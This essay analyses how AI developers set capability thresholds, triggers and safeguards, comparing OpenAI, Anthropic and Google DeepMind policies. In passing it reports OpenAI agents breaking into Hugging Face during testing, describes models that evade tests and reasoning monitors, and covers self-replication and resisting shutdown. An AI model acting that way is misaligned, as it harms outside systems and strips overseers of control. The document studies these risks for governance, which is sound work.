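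OpenAI gives a leading and a lagging indicator of Critical self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is the sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024. At one new model generation every four weeks, OpenAI would go through about three generations in three months before it could confirm the change using this indicator. The lagging indicator is good evidence of what has happened but useless as the only trigger. The method Anterola and colleagues propose for automated research, which is to look for a model that breaks the established trend in AI progress, has a similar weakness. The acceleration has to begin before anyone can detect it, so the developer needs to have its safeguards largely built by then.

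Anthropic's 2025 rule was to repeat its full tests after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of improvements after training. The rule also worked as an early marker, because a developer can estimate a training run's effective compute before the run starts, and so before the model has any test scores. The developer can use this estimate only to decide when to test, because no one can infer a dangerous ability directly from a quantity of compute.

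At the growth rates Anthropic estimated in 2025 for larger training runs and better algorithms, effective compute would rise fourfold in a little under seven months, so a company on trend would reach the rule's compute limit and its six-month limit at about the same time. The compute limit matters most when a company makes a sudden jump, and the six-month limit matters most when it keeps improving an old model. In the invented example, testing only every six months would lower the trigger from 2.3 hours to 1.1.

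Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared include rules about how often to test, according to Anterola and colleagues, but the rules differ. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models as a whole, every three to six months. OpenAI tests before each significant release, and it can also test a version of a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its employees, and another before release to the public. Under EU rules, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating, as Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains. A review tied to a stage of development is better at catching a sudden jump in capability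 than a review on a fixed schedule, but it gives no protection during a long stage.

A newer proposal would use a measurement from the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own figures, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises them:

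| Logarithm of perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| below 0.8 | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Pachocki expects further abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on a limit and promise not to pass it until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a marker because it also reflects gains in efficiency. A METR staff member made this point in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

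Its main weakness is that researchers matched the figures to abilities only afterwards. Pachocki himself stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. A developer can therefore tell from a falling figure that something new is coming, but may not be testing for the right thing. A measurement at the first stage also misses the effect of later training, which matters a great deal. GPT-4's ability to reason step by step led to much stronger reasoning models, and part of OpenAI's gain came from later training.

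### Early triggers and harmless models

One objection to a very early trigger is that it will nearly always fire on a harmless model. In the example, a model that scores 2.3 hours can on average do tasks of about 4.5 hours when users draw out its full ability. If task length doubles every four months, the developer's models are still 11 months away from the danger level of 32 hours. Restricting users at that point would deprive them of nearly a year of useful work and prevent almost no harm.

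OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they could slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI could justify this for a model that finds unknown flaws in browsers, but the same friction would bring no benefit for a model 11 months short of that ability.

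The best reply is to separate building safeguards from switching them on. The developer in the example could start building safeguards at 2.3 hours and switch them on at 6.4 hours, the trigger for a developer whose safeguards are already built. Users of a 3-hour model would then notice nothing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led AGI project, applies the same principle to reporting. It proposes requiring staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would pause development.

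This separation also changes the decision rule. Suppose that building safeguards early is a fifth as much of a burden as imposing them on users of a harmless model, and that a miss is still 50 times as bad as imposing them needlessly. The probability of danger that justifies starting work then falls from about 2% to about 0.4%. The probability in question also changes. The developer now needs to know the chance that one of its models will become dangerous before the safeguards are ready, which can be high even when the current model is certainly harmless.

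A developer that is willing to delay a release may not need to prepare early. It could set its trigger at 6.4 hours and hold back any model that exceeds it while it builds the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning, but it had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards for months. A developer that started from nothing might have to wait the full six months while its competitors carried on, and would be under great pressure to release before the safeguards were ready. The case for a very early trigger is therefore strongest if one doubts that companies will wait.

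Waiting also does little to prevent harm during development. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, and a thief can steal the weights of a model that its developer has never released. A developer that finds such a danger only when testing the finished model has already been exposed to it, so for these risks the trigger has to fire on an earlier model.

The sceptic has a stronger point about what to build. Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined in 2023 because it found it hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Developers who start too early may build filters for the wrong kind of attack. They can reduce this waste by starting with protections they will need whatever abilities appear, such as secure test environments, limits on internet access and monitoring of every model that can use tools. OpenAI spent much of August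 2026 adding these to its systems while Astra was on hold.

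## What a trigger obliges a developer to do

When a trigger fires, the developer needs to know what to do next. For Astra, OpenAI had little more than a general instruction to halt. An if-then commitment is supposed to specify the response before the model exists, but a developer can write one that leaves several parts of that response undecided.

### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has six parts. It names a capability, the threat it creates, a safeguard, and the stage at which the safeguard must be in place (training, use by the company's own staff, or release). It also names who decides, and what happens if the safeguard isn't ready. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for helping people with little training to make known biological or chemical weapons, and their policies fill in the parts like this:

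| Part | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, "non-novel" weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | significantly helps people with basic technical training |
| Threat | novices who create a known biological or chemical threat | individuals and small teams who use the product or steal the weights |
| Safeguard | enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
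| Stage | before release, with security during development | as long as the company has such models |
| Who decides | company leaders, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If the safeguard is missing | no release | not specified |

The threat deserves a separate entry because the right safeguard depends on it. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people with unfiltered access. They are more likely to get it through a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, than through theft. If the threat were a foreign state's weapons programme, the same capability would call for much better protection against theft.

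At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who judge whether the safeguards are good enough also run the business. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation, but a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, of their decision. They need approval from both only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. Google DeepMind also decides internally. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's rule that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

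OpenAI's rule for a missing safeguard is clear, though it depends on what its leaders consider sufficient. Anthropic has no such rule for this threshold. Its policy requires a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, a term Anthropic reserves for models past its threshold for automated research. If attackers found a reliable way around the weapons filters of a less capable model, Anthropic would have failed to maintain its protections, but the policy would not require it to withdraw the model. The policy does say that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the rules do not cover.

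### A list, an argument or a review

Anthropic's early policies linked each safety level to a list of required controls. With a list, engineers know what to build and outsiders can check whether they have built it. Anthropic still considers the pressure this put on its staff a success of the policy. But a list written years in advance may require a control that turns out to be useless and leave out one that matters. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced much of the detail in ASL-3 with general standards and requirements for meeting them. In 2026 it stopped listing controls for future levels, calling the practice "overly rigid".

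Version 3 of the policy instead sets out what a developer should be able to show. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is close to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries in which failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI because developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

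A safety case for the weapons threshold might run as follows:

1. The main claim is that releasing the model does not make a catastrophe caused by an individual or a small team significantly more likely.
2. Such people could get dangerous help in two ways, by using the product or by stealing the weights.
3. The product is safe enough because filters block dangerous requests, jailbreaks are hard to find, and staff quickly notice and stop people who use them. The evidence includes attacks by outside testers and reports from people whom the company pays to find jailbreaks.
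4. The weights are safe enough because the company controls which software its staff can install, which would stop an opportunistic thief. The evidence comes from security tests.

Critics can dispute any of these steps. There may be a third route, such as training another model on the first one's answers, or the testers may have given up sooner than a real attacker would. A list of controls gives critics fewer claims to dispute, because a developer can complete every item without claiming that the risk is low.

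The argument can also change as models improve. For misaligned AI, Anthropic expects the first arguments to be fairly simple and to rely heavily on what the model cannot do. In this approach, the trigger is the point at which testers can no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and the developer must instead show that its safeguards work.

The weakness is that nobody has defined "strong". Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments, ideally under national regulation, with auditors or standards organisations filling the gap until then. It doesn't promise to meet its own recommendation in every case. On weapons, it promises only the part about keeping up its ASL-3 protections, which is still close to a list of safeguards.

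OpenAI has added checks that do not depend on a model reaching a threshold. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehavior. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody planned for.

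In November OpenAI set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life:

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| research | sealed test environments |
| use by OpenAI's staff | alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, and close monitoring |
| public release | protection against misuse and misalignment at scale |

The safety reviews between these stages apply even to a model that has passed no threshold. Such reviews would have been useful before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI underestimated what its model could do. A threshold helps only if the developer's estimate of the model's capabilities is roughly right, while a sealed environment still contains a model that is more capable than anyone thought.

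However, reviewers can't work out from a review date how much protection a model needs. They still have to ask whether it could help someone make a weapon before deciding whether it needs weapons filters. Reviewing harmless models also takes time, and reviewers who have approved dozens of them may stop looking closely. OpenAI has sensibly kept its capability thresholds alongside the reviews, since the thresholds help determine how strict the safeguards must be, while the reviews set the deadline for having them ready.

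### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Such policies normally provided for halting. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found conditions for halting both development and release.

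Version 3.0 removed that language and separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version keeps the division:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers: a strong argument that |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
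| Novel chemical or biological weapons | extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | even well-funded teams will not become significantly more dangerous, which probably requires security near RAND's SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the level of risk | the AI will not carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
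| Automated research | ambitious security research, full logs of critical AI development, alignment tests, reports with outside review | neither state-backed users nor the company's own staff, including its chief executive, can cause a catastrophe with the models' help |

SL4 is RAND's second-highest security level and should protect model weights against theft by states. Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to reach a similar standard on its own. Its plan and its recommendation differ little at the lowest threshold, where Anthropic expects to meet both, and differ more as the danger grows.

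Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on all developers, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a second reason. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic, which runs the tests itself, had an incentive not to make that finding. A strict consequence can therefore make a trigger less likely to fire, and removing it may make the company's reports more honest.

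The promise to pause had always been conditional. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was near. The 2024 version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then try to persuade the US government to act.

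Critics still felt misled. According to Williams and Freund, many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Some critics say the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause.

Williams and Freund think the change gives up something valuable, because a pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious and might have pushed others to act, while a report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their policies without becoming more transparent. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped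 it and explained why, and that the last was the best choice. They wanted more promises that put little burden on the company whatever its competitors do, such as a minimum number of staff working on safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

The strength of the collective action argument depends on the threat. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model, so one company's pause achieves little if others offer similar models without safeguards. The argument is weaker for harm that a developer's own model causes during development. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies' safeguards made no difference, and stricter controls at OpenAI alone could have prevented the attack. Anthropic's third threshold, misaligned AI, covers much of this risk, but the company's own plan for it also consists mainly of reporting.

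The remaining duty to delay applies only in two cases. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, it must delay until it has matched their protection.

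A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability adds safeguards, but if Anthropic can't establish what its competitors are doing, the duty to delay does not apply. The second condition is also hard to meet. If five competitors each had an independent 90% chance of being able to make a strong argument, the chance that all five could do so would be 59%. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

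A company may still hold back when no rule requires it. Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Such a delay suggests that a company is willing to hold back, but outsiders cannot use its policy to predict the next delay.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more information. Its Risk Reports must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and they also cover the most capable models it uses only internally. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, and Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress on them. At least 200 employees see the full reports. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information a safety researcher would need. Williams and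 Freund consider the reports and the roadmap valuable but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

### Thresholds in law

Two sets of rules now require large developers to have thresholds, although neither sets the capability levels. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires them to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. The EU's Code of Practice adds a safety margin to each developer's risk tiers and requires the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before proceeding.

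OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its published framework under both. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards. OpenAI also has to record why it considers a risk acceptable. The document puts in writing OpenAI's practice of treating a model as past a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule that out.

The legal document covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons has almost the same wording as OpenAI's High threshold, so the capability required is about the same. The law did widen the coverage by restoring a risk category, harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had called persuasion and removed from its own framework. OpenAI is still working out how to assess it and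 has not set any tiers for it.

A developer that must follow its published framework has a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its scaling policy. Regulators may therefore find some of the more ambitious promises harder to enforce.

Governments can also act after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI then announced agreements with four outside evaluators, which it linked to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. METR will assess alignment and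 monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. The evaluators will supply evidence that OpenAI used to gather mostly itself, but under the Preparedness Framework its leaders still decide whether to release a model.

### Why a ladder's level does not name an action

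Levels of AGI supplies only the first of the six parts, the capability. A developer who knows that a system is an Expert AGI still does not know which threat to guard against. The system might find flaws in software, speed up AI research or help a beginner make a weapon, and each threat needs a different safeguard.

The right action also depends on how people use the system. Suppose three companies each have a model rated Expert AGI. The first offers it to the public through a website, so it needs filters and a way to detect misuse. The second wants to publish the weights. Filters would hardly help because anyone could remove them, so the company has to determine whether the model is dangerous before publishing. The third uses the model only in its own laboratory, where the model can change code and reach the internet. That company can worry less about beginners with bad intentions, but it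 needs to monitor the model itself.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, where greater capability makes higher levels possible but doesn't require them. A hospital could use an Expert system to suggest diagnoses and still leave every prescription to a doctor. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI leaves companies a similar choice, since it depends partly on how much access a model has.

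In OpenAI's legal framework, the risk tiers for loss of control most resemble a ladder. A tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert at complex, sustained tasks, and a tier 3 model beats the best experts at most complex projects. But the tiers also cover the ability to escape detection. A tier 2 model can reliably evade several kinds of test and the monitoring of its written reasoning, and at tier 3 monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. These evasion criteria show a developer that it needs protection that does not rely on watching the model, which the comparison with experts alone would not show. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory and does not assign a particular safeguard to each.

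OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits that would use perplexity, together with other tests, as a general measure of capability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. For that limit, a developer would use perplexity to decide when to stop and check whether people can still monitor its model. OpenAI has not settled who would enforce the limits.

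## Few general levels or many domain thresholds

OpenAI's proposed limits would use a general measure for the whole model, while its current triggers treat biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately. A model reaches a level on a capability ladder by meeting a standard on most tasks, but it triggers safeguards by reaching any one of several danger levels. The same test scores can therefore place a model in the middle of a ladder and still trigger safeguards.

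### Two rules for combining scores

Because Morris and colleagues rate a general system on most tasks, a few exceptional scores do not raise its level. Suppose testers give a model these invented scores on ten abilities, as percentiles of skilled adults:

| Ability | Percentile |
|---|---|
| finding software flaws | 99 |
| writing | 62 |
| programming | 58 |
| mathematics | 55 |
| creativity | 54 |
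| social skills | 52 |
| planning | 51 |
| laboratory biology | 45 |
| learning new skills | 35 |
| spatial reasoning | 30 |

The model's median score is 53, which is about average, and one of its abilities is exceptional. Suppose also that the developer has set its triggers at the 95th percentile for finding software flaws and the 80th for laboratory biology. Real triggers mostly concern what people could do with the model's help, but the rule for combining results is the same.

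| Rule | Score that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| six of ten abilities must reach the level | sixth highest, 52 | Competent |
| nine of ten abilities must reach the level | ninth highest, 35 | Emerging |
| any one ability must pass its trigger | software flaws, 99 | add cybersecurity safeguards |

The ladder's rating depends on the pass mark, which Morris and colleagues leave open. With either pass mark, though, the rating would stay the same if the model's score for finding software flaws fell from 99 to 55, while the alarm would stop. An average would hide the danger almost as well, falling by only 4.4 points, from 54.1 to 49.7.

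A second model that scored 78 on every ability would be better than the first at nine of the ten and Competent with either pass mark, yet it would set off no trigger. If the developer has put the triggers in the right places, this is the correct result, because the first model is more dangerous despite being less able overall.

GPT-6 Astra resembles the first model. OpenAI classified it as Critical on cybersecurity alone, although it scored no higher on Artificial Analysis' general index than the model it replaced.

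Within a single threat, the rule changes from "any" to "all", because a person who wants to make a weapon has to complete every step. This is why Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to lead to severe harm. If there are five independent steps and a beginner with AI has an 80% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is 33%. If the model is bad at one step and the chance there falls to 10%, the overall chance falls to 4%. The weakest step therefore limits the danger of each path to harm, and the developer has to act if the most dangerous path is dangerous enough. A developer that tests abilities one at a time, without working out which paths they complete, can raise an alarm over a model that is excellent at four steps and useless at the fifth.

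### Why one domain needs several thresholds

Developers divide a domain further because the same general skill can help different people do different kinds of harm. OpenAI separates its biological and chemical thresholds in three ways:

| Distinction | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| who gets help | a novice with basic technical training | an expert |
| which weapon | a known threat | a highly dangerous new one |
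| who does the work | a person with the model's help | the model itself, connected to laboratory equipment |

A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human intervention, even if the agent is known and already regulated.

Help for novices mainly increases the number of people who could attack, and OpenAI expects it to make terrorism with known agents more likely and more frequent. Help for experts mainly increases the damage from a single attack. OpenAI estimates that a new agent as severe as those the US public health agency puts in its most dangerous class could kill millions.

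The two groups also need different things from a model. A beginner needs reliable help with every practical step. An expert already has the laboratory skills and may need help with only one hard design problem. A model that is excellent at design but poor at practical advice could therefore enable the expert but not the beginner. Such a model would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical without meeting its definition of High, even though OpenAI ranks Critical above High. Anthropic avoids this problem by not ranking its thresholds.

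Anthropic's more advanced threshold, for novel weapons, covers AI that can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main obstacle. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could do without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds instead separate more of the same attacks from new kinds of attack. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the volume of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a general goal. OpenAI does not define these levels by whether the user is a novice or an expert, because the user's skill matters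 much less when the model works alone.

### How OpenAI chooses its domains

OpenAI calls a domain with thresholds a Tracked Category, and a domain must pass five tests to become one:

| Test | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm |
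| Severe | at least one plausible threat would reach OpenAI's bar for severe harm |
| Net new | the same people could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it |

The tests keep the list short and exclude harms that may be very serious in total but develop slowly enough for society to correct them.

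OpenAI used this approach in April 2025 to break up an older category called Model Autonomy, which had combined three abilities:

| Ability | Meaning | Status since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable | Tracked Category with High and Critical thresholds |
| Long-range autonomy | carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Research Category |
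| Autonomous replication and adaptation | surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Research Category |

OpenAI separated self-improvement from the other two abilities because it could cause a rapid rise in capabilities that is hard to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. It also requires different tests. A model could be excellent at designing training experiments under supervision but unable to keep a copy of itself running on a rented server. A single autonomy score would have to be either the average or the higher of the two results, and the developer couldn't tell from either number which safeguard to build.

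The test of measurability is the hardest to defend. A danger does not become smaller because nobody has a good test for it, and poor measurement is normally a reason for more caution. But a developer can't tell when a model crosses a threshold it can't measure, so the threshold would have no practical effect. OpenAI's compromise is the research list. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company is working on threat models and advanced tests for the five areas on the list, which also include nuclear and radiological weapons. The compromise works only if that research produces results before the capabilities arrive, and OpenAI has set no deadline for it.

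### How Anthropic gave up a single scale

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much closer to a ladder. It used one series of numbers, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for both models and the safeguards they needed. Morris and colleagues noted at the time that the leading systems counted as ASL-2. Because each level applied to the whole model, a single dangerous ability was enough to move a model to a higher level and subject it to all of that level's requirements.

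In October 2024 Anthropic redefined ASL to refer only to groups of safeguards, and described what a model could do in a separate list of Capability Thresholds. Anthropic explained that it could then target safeguards at specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories", as with the biology filters for Claude Opus 4. Strictly, "ASL-3" now describes the safeguards a model has, or those its abilities require, rather than the model itself.

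The old usage survived in conversation. In 2025, the forum commenter on Claude Opus 4 still treated ASL-3 as a property of models. Later accounts also apply the new meaning to the past. Williams and Freund describe the ASLs of the first policy as the required safeguards, but according to Anthropic's change log, the term then referred to models too.

The same revision removed a trigger that had served as a proxy for danger in general. Anthropic had required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt on its own, because it wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. By October 2024 it believed this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more tests and faster preparation but does not automatically require new safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI put nearly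 the same ability on its research list.

In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. It considered this needlessly complex, because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In the same update it added a threshold for AI that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split its threshold for AI research into one for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

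If a framework has two thresholds in each of three domains, as OpenAI's does, and models always pass the lower threshold in a domain before the higher one, they can pass the six thresholds in 90 different orders. A general scale on which level 1 means "all three lower thresholds" and level 2 means "all three higher thresholds" fits only the 36 orders in which every lower threshold comes first. In the other 54, a model reaches the higher threshold in one domain while it is still below the lower one in another, so it belongs to no level. Some orders are much more likely than others, especially if abilities tend to rise together, so the real share of cases that don't fit the scale could be far from 60%.

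By May 2025, the numbers on Anthropic's capability thresholds already no longer matched its safeguard levels. Its ASL-3 security standard applied both to a biological threshold called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and to a research threshold called AI R&D-4.

Anthropic's old rule required it to consider the next danger once it had a model one level below that danger. It replaced this rule with a promise to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The new rule suits a list without levels, but it makes the review happen later, because a company upgrades its safeguards when a model has reached a threshold or may have reached one. A fixed review date for each domain would have kept the early deadline without requiring levels.

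Since February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs only to describe protections for existing models. Its threshold for automated research can now be met without any particular model meeting it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, although it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go. A scale that sorts models into levels can express only the statement about the model.

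### The case for coarse levels

A short scale is easier to use than a list of thresholds. A journalist or a member of parliament can remember that a Competent system matches the median skilled adult and an Expert system reaches the top tenth. Morris and colleagues want the levels to be a common language, so that people can compare models and policymakers can write clear criteria.

Domain thresholds are much harder to use outside the documents that define them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons needs four footnotes, which define the weapons (as harmful as COVID-19 or worse), the team, the number of specialists and the baseline world without the model. That baseline world has only the best AI models of 2023, whereas OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021. A later baseline makes a threshold harder to reach, because the help that people could already get from AI in 2023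 no longer counts. To find out which company has the stricter rule, an outsider has to work through such details for every domain.

With the labels High and Critical, OpenAI tries to give domain thresholds the advantages of a ladder. The labels are short enough for a news story, but they leave out distinctions. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the company as deciding whether "risks" reach the high or critical levels, but the framework applies the labels to capabilities, and a model with a High capability may pose little risk once its safeguards work. "High" also means different things in different domains. In biology it refers to what a novice could do, and in self-improvement to how much OpenAI's own researchers gain, so two High ratings are not equally dangerous.

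General levels are also the better guide to effects that depend on breadth. Most jobs involve many abilities, so a government that wants to know whether AI will replace office workers learns little from one exceptional score and needs the "most tasks" rule instead.

### What a list leaves out

A list of thresholds covers only the dangers that its authors thought of and chose to include. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have chosen different domains:

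| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| biological and chemical weapons | thresholds | thresholds | thresholds |
| nuclear and radiological weapons | none | research list | thresholds |
| cyberattack | none since February 2026 | thresholds | thresholds |
| automated AI research | threshold | thresholds | thresholds |
| AI that works against its operators | threshold | research list | covered together with automated research |
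| harmful manipulation | none | none | thresholds |

Only two of the six domains have thresholds from all three companies. A company may still monitor a danger for which it has no threshold, as Anthropic does with cyberattacks, but it has not said in advance what result would make it act.

The lists also differ in how finely they divide a domain. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added its lower Tracked Capability Levels only in certain domains, which makes sense if some dangers give useful early signs and others don't. Because of this unevenness, the number of levels a model has passed is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

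A trigger based on a general measure, such as OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity, could catch a danger that nobody listed, though it would not identify it. Anthropic included a threshold for automated research partly because faster AI research could make all the other threats on its list "(and more)" develop very quickly. That threshold therefore also gives some warning of unlisted dangers, but only of those that result from faster research.

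### Harm from combined abilities

Two abilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If the threshold for each is the 95th percentile, a model at the 90th percentile in both crosses neither, even if the combination is enough for a serious attack. Developers can't simply test every combination, since ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. They have to start from a specific threat and work out which combinations matter.

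OpenAI has done this for cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. A model with both might get around OpenAI's sealed test environments and monitoring, and could then compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. So a High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, as well as safeguards against misuse.

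The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the thresholds were worrying, especially in cybersecurity, and noted that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. Under the framework's main table, a model that was High in self-improvement but not in cybersecurity would need only stronger security. It could do a large share of OpenAI's research, including research on its successors, without triggering the misalignment safeguards. The research list closes part of this gap. If a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category, OpenAI may require a report on its safeguards against misalignment, but it calls this a "potential response", which is weaker than the requirements attached to a threshold.

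Morris and colleagues also warn that a system which acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous. The danger comes partly from an ability the model lacks, so tests for harmful skills alone would not distinguish a model with good judgement from one without it. A ladder's full profile of scores would show the difference, provided the rater publishes it and not only the overall level.

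### The testing burden

Every threshold needs its own tests, and many contain more than one condition. OpenAI's six thresholds contain ten conditions, because four of them can be met in two ways. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month testing interval. The company later doubled it because the short interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

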